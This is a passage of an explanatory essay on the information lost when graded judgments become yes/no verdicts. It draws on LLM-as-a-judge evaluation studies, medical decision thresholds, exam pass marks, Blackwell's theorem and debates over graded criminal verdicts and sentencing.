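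The existing data sets for this experiment contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted the other answer. They tried a range of values based on what they had measured in the models. The 31% therefore shows how bad the problem could be if people's tie-breaking falls within that range. Finding out wouldn't take much data. In the simulations, collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. But marking every acceptable answer takes human raters more effort than choosing one.

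### Language models on different scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the range of a scale affects how closely models match people. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Li and colleagues then compared the average human and model scores using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if either people or models consistently score higher. The intraclass correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

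Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so someone could give 3.7 out of 5. The study compared numerical ranges and didn't include a yes/no question, so its result isn't evidence in favour of coarse scales. The choice of scale also mattered much less than the task. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, but 0.517 for judging open-ended chatbot answers, where the 0–10 scale did best.

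Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a small advantage for finer scales. After conversion to a seven-point range, models' ratings of sentiment and toxicity differed from the human average by 0.44 points on scales of 0–1 and 0–100, and by 0.55 points on scales of 1–7 and −3 to 3. The misleading zero may explain some of the finer scales' advantage.

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) directly compares yes/no verdicts with scales. Developers often have a model score several answers to the same prompt and keep the best one as training material. In the study, three judges scored 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts in several formats. With yes/no verdicts, at least two answers tied for first place on 77–78% of prompts, so the choice between them was random. Such ties occurred on 60–66% of prompts with a 1–5 scale and 40–47% with a 0–100 scale.

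The 0–100 scale was much coarser in practice than its 101 values suggest. The judges used only 33 to 37 of them, mostly multiples of five. After accounting for how unevenly the judges used these values, Gondara and colleagues estimate that the scale was equivalent to one with 7 to 12 equally used levels, compared with three or four for the 1–5 scale.

They checked the choices against earlier GPT-4 scores to see whether the finer scores were also better. One judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, picked a top-rated answer 51% of the time with yes/no, 58% with 1–5 and 61% with 0–100. Random choices would have been top-rated 36% of the time. These figures measure agreement with another model, which may make the same mistakes as the judges.

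Some common statistics don't show the disadvantage of yes/no verdicts. Suppose the right order of three answers is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C. The judge has put nothing in the wrong order, and Kendall's tau-b, a popular measure of rank agreement, gives a score of 0.82 out of 1. But someone picking the best answer from these verdicts will choose A only half the time. Measured by tau-b, yes/no was the best format for two of the three judges.

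Gondara and colleagues then trained 66 small models on different selections of answers. Selecting answers by a judge's scores generally worked better than selecting them at random. Yes/no scoring did worse than the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons and worse than the 0–100 scale in 11 of 12, but the gaps were too small for an experiment of this size to confirm that any format beat another. The results therefore don't rule out that yes/no scoring is modestly worse.

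Much of that loss may be avoidable when the rater is a language model, because the model assigns a probability to every possible verdict before it gives one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that averaging the possible scores by their probabilities consistently worked better than taking the most likely score. The same can be done with a yes/no question, so that an answer with a 95% chance of a yes ranks above one with 55%. Item response theory suggests that this works less well far above the cutoff, where the chance of a yes is close to 100% for good and excellent answers alike, so small errors in the probabilities can exceed the difference between them.

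### Ranking well and labelling badly

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer or phone. People had watched 1,019 recorded attempts and decided whether each one succeeded. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the right verdict on 89.7% of them. People had also given each of the 440 successful attempts two grades of 0, 0.5 or 1, one for how well the agent's actions matched the task and one for how few steps it wasted. GPT-5.5 did best on these grades, with an average of 63.5% when each level is given equal weight.

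The two percentages measure different things, and whether a successful agent wasted steps is a different question from whether it succeeded, so the drop doesn't prove that grading is inherently harder than giving a verdict. Yes/no verdicts can be just as hard. On 284 especially difficult attempts, the best judge's accuracy fell to 69.7%, about what it would have scored by calling every attempt a failure.

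Sun and colleagues also measured whether judges could put the attempts in the right order. A judge can do this perfectly and still get every label wrong, for example by giving 0.5 to wasteful attempts and 1 to average ones when people gave them 0 and 0.5. They scored ranking as the chance that a judge places a randomly chosen better attempt above a randomly chosen worse one. GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 65.6%, compared with 63.5% and 60.8% for their labels. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges can tell the levels apart better than their grades suggest, but set the cutoffs between them in the wrong places.

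The numbers support this only weakly. The gap is three to five points for those two judges, and there is none for Gemini 3 Flash. The two measures also have different baselines. A judge that gave every attempt the same grade would score 50% for ranking but only about 42% for labelling, because people used two levels for one quality and three for the other. GPT-5.5 is further above the baseline for labelling than for ranking.

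If the main problem is that the lines between grades are in the wrong places, a developer could have people grade a small sample of attempts and adjust the judge's grades to match. That would do little for the grades on how well the actions matched the task, where judges gave almost everything the top grade.

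## Where to put the cutoff, and when it costs nothing

To correct a misplaced cutoff, you have to know where it should have been. When a verdict leads to an action, the right cutoff depends on how bad a wrong yes and a wrong no would each be.

### Weighing the two mistakes

A doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability p. Treating a healthy patient is a wrong yes, or false positive, and leaving a sick patient untreated is a wrong no, or false negative. C_FP and C_FN measure how much worse the consequences of each mistake are than those of the right decision for the same patient.

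Treatment is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · C_FP. The expected cost of doing nothing is p · C_FN. Treatment is the better choice when

(1 − p) · C_FP < p · C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The cutoff depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If missing a sick patient is as bad as treating a healthy one, the cutoff is a 50% probability of illness. If missing a sick patient is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 10%.

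The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in the 1970s. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The formula is the same, because B is what a sick patient loses by going untreated and H is what a healthy patient loses by being treated.

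For example, a disease might cause a stroke in 20% of untreated patients. A drug halves that risk but causes an equally serious bleed in 1% of the people who take it, sick or healthy. Among 100 sick patients, the drug prevents ten strokes and causes one bleed, a net benefit of nine. Among 100 healthy people, it causes one bleed. The drug is therefore worth taking when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also add the patient's priorities to the formula. Someone who dreads a bleed three times as much as a stroke should take the drug only if the probability of disease is above 30%, so two patients with a 20% chance of the disease can reasonably make opposite choices.

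The rule needs a different form when the disease is the event the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot. Otherwise the chance of a clot would be counted twice, as the probability of disease and as the harm the disease does. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead compare the risk of a new clot with a cutoff equal to the harm of the drug divided by the share of clots it prevents. If the drug prevents half of all clots and causes an equally serious bleed in 1% of patients, the cutoff is 2%. Many guidelines class a five-year risk above 30% as high and a risk of 3% or less as low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues say it isn't clear how those figures were calculated.

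### The value judgment inside a cutoff

Any cutoff for action implies how much worse one kind of error is than the other, even if nobody chose that ratio deliberately. One proposed cutoff for starting statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, is a 7.5% risk of heart disease. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* calculates that this cutoff implies missing a future case is 12 times as bad as a false alarm. By the same arithmetic, the UK's 3% threshold for cancer referrals implies a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless referral. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* objects to using one threshold for every type of cancer, since the harm of the investigations, the effect of a delay and the benefit of treatment all vary. The statement "your risk is too low for a referral" therefore combines a medical fact with an opinion about how many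 needless investigations one early diagnosis is worth, though a patient may take it as purely medical fact.

Philosophers of science argued in the 1950s about who should make such judgments. Richard Rudner held that scientists can't avoid them, because they accept or reject hypotheses they can never completely verify, and how much evidence is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that a scientist's proper job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them (quoted in Henschen, *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*). *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) similarly complains that a machine learning program that returns only a category "usurps the decision maker in specifying costs of wrong decisions".

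### Ten guilty people and one innocent

In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, jurors should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997), a half-joking history of the maxim, collects many other numbers that have been used in place of ten, and read the same way, they imply quite different cutoffs.

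| Source of the number | Guilty people per innocent person | Implied cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Trajan, Roman emperor | 1 | 50% |
| Matthew Hale, 17th-century English judge | 5 | 83% |
| William Blackstone | 10 | 91% |
| John Fortescue, 15th-century English chief justice | 20 | 95% |
| Benjamin Franklin | 100 | 99% |
| Moses Maimonides, on executions | 1,000 | 99.9% |

One could also read Blackstone as wanting ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. A 91% cutoff doesn't guarantee that, as *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) points out, because the ratio also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell them from the innocent. If 900 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty and another 100 are each 10% likely, jurors who assess these probabilities correctly and apply the cutoff will convict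 the 900, including 45 innocent people, and acquit the 100, including 10 guilty ones. That is 4.5 wrongful convictions for every wrongful acquittal. The cutoff still minimises the total harm if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

### How exam boards set a pass mark

Exam boards rarely try to quantify the harm of failing a competent student or passing an incompetent one. More often, they ask experts how a barely competent, or borderline, student would perform. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* counts more than 30 ways of setting a pass mark. In the widely used Angoff method, each expert imagines 100 borderline students and estimates how many would answer each question correctly. The board averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages. If the averages for a three-question quiz are 90, 60 and 45 students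 out of 100, a borderline student should get 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.95 questions right, so the pass mark is 65%. The experts' views about harm still affect the pass mark, because an expert who worries more about dangerous doctors will probably imagine a better borderline student.

Borderline regression sets the pass mark from real performances. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* describes a version in which examiners fill in a checklist for each student and separately give a global rating, such as "clearly a family physician", "borderline" or "clearly not a family physician". The board then fits a straight line that predicts checklist scores from global ratings, and the pass mark is the predicted score for a borderline rating. For example, if a borderline rating is coded as 1 and the line is 48 + 14 × rating, the pass mark is 62.

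This needs many students, so Gray, Darling-Pomranz and colleagues (2023), in *Managing very small scale objective structured clinical examinations*, tested whether global ratings alone could decide who passed a small exam. The results agreed fairly well with those from an Angoff-based scheme, but one station became what they call a "killer" because the rating scale used the word "safe".

Different methods can give very different pass marks. Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, applied several methods to a 48-item yes/no checklist for physiotherapy students. The borderline group method sets the pass mark at the average score of the students whom examiners rated borderline. The contrasting groups method sets it where the score distribution of the students whom examiners passed crosses that of the students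 they failed. Tappan and colleagues then applied each pass mark to the scores of an earlier class of 92.

| Method | Pass mark | Students who would have passed |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 67.8% | 91 |
| Contrasting groups | 83.3% | 66 |
| Borderline group | 86.1% | 56 |

For 35 of the 92 students, the result would have depended on whether the first or last method was used. Part of the gap may arise because one panel made the Angoff estimates and a different group of examiners gave the global ratings. The examiners' pass/fail decisions also followed the patient safety items more closely than the total score, though they failed only 12 students. If they were judging safety, no cutoff on the total score could match their decisions well. Tappan and colleagues preferred a method with separate minimums for safety items and other items, under which 89 students would have passed.

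The methods don't always disagree this much. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* found no significant difference between Angoff and borderline pass marks for senior residents, but for junior residents the Angoff marks were significantly lower. *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* cites an early comparison with fairly consistent results, and later studies in which experts agreed more closely after getting feedback on their first estimates.

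Experts who use the same method can still set very different cutoffs. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) had ten teachers estimate pass marks for one exam of 120 questions. The teachers' pass marks ranged from 59% to 81% and averaged 69.1%. Those from five language models ranged only from 66% to 72% and averaged 68.9%. The same 52 of 73 students passed under either average, but this agreement doesn't show that 69% was the right standard, because the teachers and the models had received the same briefing and the same information about the students' past grades.

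Students at different universities can therefore face different cutoffs for the same work. Hope, Kluth and colleagues (2021), in *Variation in performance on common content items at UK medical schools*, cite research in which schools' pass marks for the same clinical station differed by up to 13%. Examiners also vary in strictness. When *Inter-school variations in the standard of examiners' graduation-level OSCE judgements* adjusted for this in a practice exam, the failure rate fell from 39% to 9% at one school and rose from 0% to 22% at another. A national pass mark would give every school the same cutoff, but failure rates could still differ widely. On shared written questions, Hope and colleagues found that a pass mark that failed 5% of students at the highest-scoring schools would fail up to 40% at low-scoring ones.

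### Candidates near the line

Even a pass mark in the right place gives some students the wrong verdict, because luck affects their marks. An exam's reliability is the share of the variance in its marks that reflects real differences between students. The typical size of the remaining error, the standard error of measurement, is

SD · √(1 − reliability).

With a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.8, the standard error of measurement is 10 × √0.2, or about 4.5 points. Consider a student whose true score, the average over many equivalent exams, is 2 points above the cutoff. The student fails if measurement error lowers the score by more than 2 points, which is 0.45 standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens 33% of the time. A student 5 points above the cutoff fails about one time in eight, and a student 10 points above it about one time in 80.

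If true scores also follow a bell curve and the cutoff is at the average, about 15% of all students get the wrong verdict. The marks contain the same errors, but they show which students were close enough to the cutoff to deserve another look.

Some boards move the pass mark to allow for this error. The exam that Kassab and colleagues studied had a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.91, which also gives a standard error of 4.5 points, and they subtracted it from the pass mark. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* reports pass marks with one standard error added. In the example with a standard deviation of 10, the two adjustments have these effects:

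| Student's true score | Chance of failing at the original pass mark | With the pass mark lowered by 4.5 points | With the pass mark raised by 4.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points above the standard | 33% | 7% | 71% |
| 2 points below the standard | 67% | 29% | 93% |

It makes sense to lower the pass mark if failing a competent student is the worse mistake, and to raise it if passing an incompetent one is worse. Measurement error by itself isn't a reason to move it in either direction.

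### When a cutoff costs nothing

Replacing a grade with a verdict loses nothing if the judgment is used only once, to choose between two options, and the cutoff is based on how much harm each kind of mistake does. That harm must be known in advance and be the same in every case. A doctor who will treat everyone with a risk above 10% does the same thing at 40% as at 90%, so the doctor needs only the "yes".

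In every other case, someone with the grade can do at least as well as someone with only the verdict. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) gives the general theory. It defines an experiment as any observation whose result depends, perhaps partly by chance, on the true state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected loss achievable with the other is also achievable with it. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever a person could produce the second experiment's result from the first's without knowing the true state. A verdict meets this condition because anyone with the grade and the cutoff can work it out, and can then make the same decision as someone with only the verdict.

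The grade is strictly better than the verdict when the best action differs between cases with the same verdict. Take 400 patients in four groups of 100, whose chances of having a disease are 5%, 20%, 40% and 90%. A clinic records "yes" for everyone above 10%, the right cutoff for prescribing a mild drug. A surgeon later uses the records to decide on a risky operation. A needless operation does 3 units of harm and a missed patient 2, so surgery is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is above 60%. The patients marked "yes" have an average chance of 50%, so a surgeon who sees only the verdicts does best to operate on nobody. That leaves 155 sick patients without surgery, for a total harm of 310 units. With the original probabilities, the surgeon would operate only on the 90% group, which means 10 needless operations and 65 missed patients, for a total harm of 160 units.

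Turning a judgment into a yes/no verdict can discard information that is needed when new evidence arrives, even if the action and its consequences stay the same. Suppose two patients have a 9% and a 1% chance of disease, so both get a "no" at the 10% cutoff. Each then has a blood test and gets a result that is five times as common in sick people as in healthy people. The first patient's chance rises to 33% and the second's to 5%. Only the first needs treatment, but a doctor who kept only the two "no" verdicts can't tell which patient that is.

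Blackwell's result compares a grade with a verdict made from that same grade, so it doesn't show that a careless marker's grades are better than an expert's verdicts. The converse theorem, which Blackwell (1953) extended in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, implies that verdicts are better for at least one decision if they can't be derived from the grades. The theory therefore doesn't determine whether to offer raters two options or five, since people may answer differently when the form changes.

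### "The decision is binary anyway"

Many final decisions are yes or no, and people often defend yes/no records on those grounds, but this meets only part of the first condition. There are also often more options than it seems. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) considers a doctor who can also order a test before deciding whether to treat. The doctor then needs two cutoffs, and should withhold treatment below the lower one, test first between them, and treat without testing above the upper one. A hospital with ten free beds needs to know which ten patients would benefit most, and it can't learn this from a list of thirty patients marked yes.

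Someone designing the system may also not know how serious each kind of error will be. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) reviewed papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that most of them used measures suited to a fixed cutoff or a fixed number of selected cases, although the right cutoff is often uncertain. It recommends measures that cover a range of plausible cutoffs instead.

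A better defence of yes/no decisions is that people should know the rules beforehand. The US Supreme Court gave this reason in 1982 for setting standards of proof in advance instead of case by case. But an institution can announce a fixed cutoff and still keep the grades.

Sometimes a verdict is meant to stop other people from using the grade. Hope and colleagues report that critics of Step 1, part of the US medical licensing exam, argued that the focus on scores led people to undervalue students' other achievements. Step 1 results now show only a pass or a fail. Hiding scores for this reason doesn't conflict with Blackwell's theorem, which concerns what a person can do with information, not whether everyone should have it.

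## Degree and doubt in legal verdicts

A criminal verdict reduces two graded judgments to a single answer: how blameworthy the defendant's conduct was, and how sure the jurors are that it took place. A man who hit back slightly harder than self-defence allows may get the same verdict as one who beat up a stranger for fun, and a defendant caught on camera may likewise be treated the same as one identified by a single nervous witness.

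Culpability comes in degrees. But a defendant either threw the punch or didn't, even if other people are unsure which. A shorter sentence may be right for a less culpable person, but a sentence shortened because of doubt is too long if the person is innocent and too short if the person is guilty.

### Smooth and bumpy laws

In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, Kolber (2016) calls a law smooth if a gradual change in its input, such as culpability, gradually changes its output, such as sentence length, as with a dimmer switch. Under a bumpy law, as with an ordinary light switch, some changes in the input have no effect and others have a dramatic one.

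In Arkansas, selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence. The increase is the same at 100 feet as at 900, but there is none at 1,001. Self-defence law has an equally sharp cutoff, although reasonable force can't be measured the way distance can. Someone who uses slightly more force than was reasonable may spend several years in prison for aggravated assault, even though reasonable force would have been no crime.

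Kolber argues that neither of the leading theories of punishment supports such jumps. Retributivists think people deserve punishment in proportion to how serious their offense was. Consequentialists justify punishment by its good effects, such as deterring crime and keeping dangerous people off the streets, which usually increase gradually with the danger. Kolber accepts that bumpy laws can be cheaper to apply, leave officials less discretion and give people clearer notice of what is illegal, but thinks criminal law is bumpier than these benefits require.

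Some apparent jumps in punishment disappear once every relevant factor is counted. Suppose two people drive home equally drunk, and one of them hits and kills a skateboarder. If the law punishes that driver much more, the difference seems abrupt because the two were equally reckless. Many people think the harm itself also matters, and on that view the penalty is much larger because the harm is. The driver would have deserved less punishment for hitting a dog, and less still for hitting a street sign.

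Court judges can restore some of the lost degree by giving a lighter sentence to a person who barely broke the law. They cannot sentence a person who fell just short of breaking it, and a minimum sentence set by law may limit how lenient they can be.

### Drawing the line without knowing the sentence

Recklessness shows how hard it can be to apply a cutoff. In many American states, a reckless killing is manslaughter, but a sufficiently reckless one is murder. In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, Kolber (2021) compares two drivers who each kill a pedestrian. One is just over the legal alcohol limit and fails to stop completely at a junction. The other is at three times the limit and speeding in the wrong direction. Prosecutors might charge the first with manslaughter and the second with murder, but many cases fall between them.

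The jury has to decide whether the driver showed "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Kolber thinks jurors can tell from this phrase that indifference comes in degrees, but get little help in finding the cutoff. He compares their task to looking at a hundred women lined up by height and saying where the tall ones begin, without knowing whether "tall" means tall enough to reach a shelf or tall enough to play professional basketball.

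Jurors could choose between manslaughter and murder more easily if they knew the sentence for each. If manslaughter carried up to ten years and murder at least eleven, they could ask whether this driver deserved more than ten. Courts ordinarily keep that information from them. The cost-ratio rule places a cutoff according to how bad each kind of mistake would be, so jurors who don't know what will follow from either verdict lack information they need to apply it.

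One defence of keeping the sentence from jurors is that they should decide the facts and leave the law and the sentence to the judge. If they knew the sentence and thought it too harsh, they might acquit someone the prosecution had proved guilty. Kolber replies that this division fails when the jury must also decide where the legal threshold lies. A smoother law would also reduce the effect of mistakes. If sentences rose gradually with recklessness, two juries that judged the same driver slightly differently would produce only slightly different sentences.

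### Rules, standards and context

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "no driving above 60 miles per hour", from standards, such as "no driving at an unsafe speed". The rule is easy to apply, but it prohibits a careful driver from doing 65 on an empty road and allows another to do 59 on a crowded, icy one. The standard lets police officers and courts consider the ice and the traffic, but it also gives them more discretion, which they may use arbitrarily or with bias.

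A standard can therefore preserve context and still discard degree. Kolber makes the point with fines, and the two distinctions combine in four ways:

| | One fixed penalty | A penalty that rises by degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | $100 for driving above 60 mph | $10 for each mile per hour above 60 |
| Standard | $100 for driving at an unsafe speed | A fine that rises with the danger |

Drivers doing 61 and 90 both pay $100 under the fixed rule, but $10 and $300 under the graded one. The legal scholar Kevin Clermont, in *Rules, Standards, and Such* (2020), proposes a classification closer to the columns of this table than to its rows. He distinguishes binary directives, which require the decision-maker to answer yes or no, from scalar directives, which require a position on a scale. The question "Was the speed unsafe?" is binary, however much context goes into the answer.

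### Why punishment is hard to smooth

Eisenberg (2021), in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, accepts that smooth laws would be fairer but doubts that courts can deliver them. Fines and prison terms can be adjusted in small amounts, but there is a jump between a punishment served at home and one served in prison. Studies of people awaiting trial link even short periods in jail to worse outcomes later, though part of that link could reflect differences between the people who are detained and those who aren't.

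Rhode Island has tried to make home confinement with electronic monitoring equal in severity to prison or jail by making it last twice as long. People who qualify can choose between the two, and all of them have chosen home confinement since the programme began in 1989. This suggests that two months at home is still a lighter punishment than one month inside, at least for people who qualify.

Eisenberg suggests reducing the step between freedom and prison by letting prisoners out for work, study or weekends with their families. Some European prisons already try to make life inside resemble life outside. In Germany, prisoners wear their own clothes, cook their own meals and hold keys to their cells. But even a shorter sentence leaves a person with a criminal record. The stigma of a conviction can outlast the sentence, and in the United States many legal restrictions continue after release.

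In *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, from the same symposium, Katz and Sandroni (2021) defend all-or-nothing law without relying on such practical difficulties. They argue that giving 60% of the treatment to a case that is 60% of the way towards being self-defence presupposes a ranking of the in-between cases, and that such a ranking usually doesn't exist.

An example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott concerns the word "crowd". A thousand people are scattered across Hyde Park, and six angry people stand close together, shouting outside a government building. Both groups are borderline crowds. Suppose they are equally good examples of a crowd. If a seventh person joins the six, that group becomes a better example, so it should now count as more of a crowd than the thousand. But one more person doesn't seem to settle that comparison. Numbers and density both matter,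 and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other.

Katz and Sandroni think that, for many legal concepts, cases don't all fall in order along a scale. When a shot kills its target, the shooter has plainly caused the death. When a shot misses but starts a buffalo stampede that tramples the victim, the chain of events is too bizarre for an ordinary finding of guilt. They argue that the cases between these extremes don't fall in order from less to more bizarre.

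Katz and Sandroni also think people's moral intuitions resist compromise. They simplify *Bush v. Canfield*, an 1818 Connecticut case about flour, into a dispute over cotton. A buyer paid $5,000 in advance towards a $10,000 order. The seller never delivered the cotton, and meanwhile its price fell to $7,000. The buyer wanted the $5,000 back. The seller offered $2,000, because a completed sale would have left the buyer $3,000 worse off. Both arguments are appealing, and the parties might well have settled by splitting the disputed $3,000. The court awarded the buyer the full $5,000, and Katz and Sandroni think most people would also feel that one side or the other must be right.

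This is a good objection to precise percentages for vague concepts, but it has less force against grading blood alcohol, driving speed or distance from a school, where a scale already exists. It is also a weaker defence of yes/no verdicts than it first appears, because a court that can't rank two borderline cases must still decide yes or no in each, so its verdicts may be arbitrary too. A single middle category could treat all borderline cases alike without ranking them, though a court would then have to decide where that category began and ended.

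### Sentences that reflect the evidence

*Half the Guilt* (Fisher, 2021) describes a "threshold model", under which a defendant goes unpunished if the evidence falls even slightly short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Once the evidence meets that standard, any remaining doubt isn't supposed to affect the sentence. Fisher contrasts this with older legal systems such as the Roman-canon tradition, where "full proof" of a serious crime required two credible witnesses, but one witness could supply "half proof" and justify a lighter penalty.

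This precedent is unattractive in some ways. Michel Foucault, whom Fisher quotes at length, described a system in which suspicion alone made a person partly guilty and officials used the first stage of punishment to extort the missing evidence.

Fisher's alternative is probabilistic sentencing. Courts could convict "beyond a reasonable doubt", by "clear and convincing evidence", or by a "preponderance of the evidence" (guilt is more likely than not). Weaker proof would bring a lighter sentence for the same crime. A few broad levels would be more realistic than exact percentages, because courts seldom have enough information to put the probability of guilt at, say, 86%. Fisher presents this as a way to explore what the law could do, not as a finished policy.

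The economist Henrik Lando argued that a year in prison deters more crime if the person serving it is more likely to be guilty, so sentences should rise with the strength of the evidence. Fisher points out that this could support the threshold model instead. If punishment deters most when guilt is most certain, perhaps courts should punish only in those cases.

Fisher argues that some punishment should be given in less certain cases because such a high standard of proof lets many guilty people go, and because many offenders are risk-takers. Suppose one policy imprisons 20% of burglars for ten years and another imprisons 40% for five. Both impose an average of two years per burglar, but burglars who don't regard ten years as twice as bad as five will find the second more frightening. This comparison leaves out innocent people, though. The law deters people by making crime worse for them than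 obeying the law, so if weaker standards of proof also put more innocent people in prison, some of the deterrence is lost.

### A ten-year sentence graded by doubt

The economists Ron Siegel and Bruno Strulovici analyse such sentences formally in *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing*. A simple calculation shows what the case for them depends on. Suppose ten years is the right sentence for a guilty defendant and zero is right for an innocent one. The harm of a mistake grows with the square of the error, so being ten years out is four times as bad as being five years out. Each error against an innocent person also counts ten times as much as an equal error in favour of a guilty one, in the spirit of Blackstone's maxim. If the probability of guilt is p, the expected harm of a sentence of s years is

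p · (10 − s)² + 10 · (1 − p) · s².

If the only choices are zero and ten years, the cutoff is the familiar 10/11, or about 91%. If any sentence is possible, the expected harm is lowest at

s = 10p / (p + 10(1 − p)).

| Probability of guilt | All-or-nothing sentence | Best graded sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 years | 0.9 years |
| 80% | 0 years | 2.9 years |
| 90% | 0 years | 4.7 years |
| 92% | 10 years | 5.3 years |
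| 95% | 10 years | 6.6 years |
| 99% | 10 years | 9.1 years |

Grading sentences by the probability of guilt helps most near the cutoff for conviction. When that probability is 91%, a five-year sentence halves the expected harm compared with either extreme, but at 99% it makes little difference.

The result depends heavily on the squares. If harm grew in proportion to the number of years, the best sentence would always be zero or ten, switching from one to the other at the same 91%. If the first weeks in prison caused most of the harm, by costing people their jobs, homes and reputations, short sentences for doubtful cases would look even worse. Eisenberg's two obstacles are therefore also objections to this kind of sentencing. It would suit fines better than prison, because a small fine is a small punishment, apart from the stigma of the conviction.

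Courts could also keep the present verdicts and add one between them. In *Justice In-Between* (2022), the legal scholar Federico Picinali uses decision theory to argue for an intermediate verdict. In the example above, a middle verdict carrying five years would do the least expected harm whenever the probability of guilt was between about 77% and 97%. It would punish some people who now go free, but it would also halve the sentences of some who now get ten years, because full conviction would require a 97% probability of guilt instead of 91%.

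### Punishing people who may be innocent

The obvious objection is that the state shouldn't punish people whose guilt it hasn't proved. If 100 defendants are each 80% likely to be guilty, all of them currently go free, including about 80 who committed the crime. Under the graded sentences in the table, all 100 go to prison for 2.9 years, so about 20 innocent people serve a total of 57 years.

Supporters of grading can reply that the present system also imprisons innocent people and gives them full sentences. Among 100 defendants who are each 95% likely to be guilty, about five are innocent. Those five serve a total of 50 years under the all-or-nothing rule and 33 under the graded one. Whether grading reduces the total suffering of innocent people therefore depends on how many cases fall on each side of the old cutoff.

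This arithmetic won't persuade someone who thinks proof beyond reasonable doubt is a right. On that view, harm to an innocent person shouldn't be traded against better deterrence, and a conviction should mean that the person committed the crime, not that they probably did. The objection is much weaker when grading only reduces sentences for people who would be convicted under the existing standard, because nobody who would have gone free before is punished. Fisher's proposal includes such reductions for cases where guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt but some doubt remains.

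Graded verdicts might also change the evidence that reaches court. Prosecutors who can win a partial conviction with a weak case have less reason to look for another witness. Jurors who disagree may also settle on the middle verdict instead of arguing further. The table assumes that the probabilities would stay the same if the verdicts changed, but they may not.

### Grading in disguise

Courts may already punish in proportion to the evidence without admitting it. Doron Teichman argues in *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt* (2017) that lesser, easier-to-prove offences have this effect. If the police find a stolen laptop in someone's flat, the prosecution may be unable to prove that the person broke into the owner's house, but able to prove that they knew the laptop was stolen. Someone who may well be the burglar then receives a lighter punishment for handling stolen goods.

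Fisher gives other examples. American jurors who have convicted a defendant often choose life imprisonment over death because they still have some doubt about guilt. Someone acquitted in a criminal court can still have to pay compensation for the same act after losing a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower. Fisher even suggests that longer sentences for repeat offenders make some sense as a way of matching punishment to the strength of the evidence, since earlier crimes make it more likely that the person committed the latest one.

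Each of these practices also has another explanation. Handling stolen goods may deserve less punishment than burglary, and a repeat offender may seem more dangerous or more blameworthy. It is therefore hard to show how much of the difference in punishment comes from doubt. The record is also ambiguous, because a conviction for a minor offence may mean that the person did something minor or that the prosecution couldn't prove something serious.

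### Scotland's third verdict

Until the end of 2025, Scottish criminal courts had three verdicts: guilty, not guilty and "not proven". The last was an acquittal with the same legal effect as not guilty, so it was not the kind of half conviction Fisher describes. The two acquittals differed in what people took them to mean. Supporters of "not proven" thought it let jurors express doubt about the prosecution's case without implying that the accused was innocent. Critics thought it left a stigma on acquitted people, gave complainers (the Scottish term for alleged victims) no clear answer, and offered jurors an easy compromise.

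Asking real jurors in Scotland about their deliberations is a contempt of court. The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, published in 2019, therefore reports an experiment with 64 mock juries, made up of 863 members of the public. Each jury watched an hour-long film of one of two trials and had up to 90 minutes to reach a verdict. The trials were of a man accused of rape who said that the woman had consented, and a man accused of assault who said that he had acted in self-defence. The researchers made the evidence in both ambiguous so that jurors would discuss the difference between not guilty and not proven.

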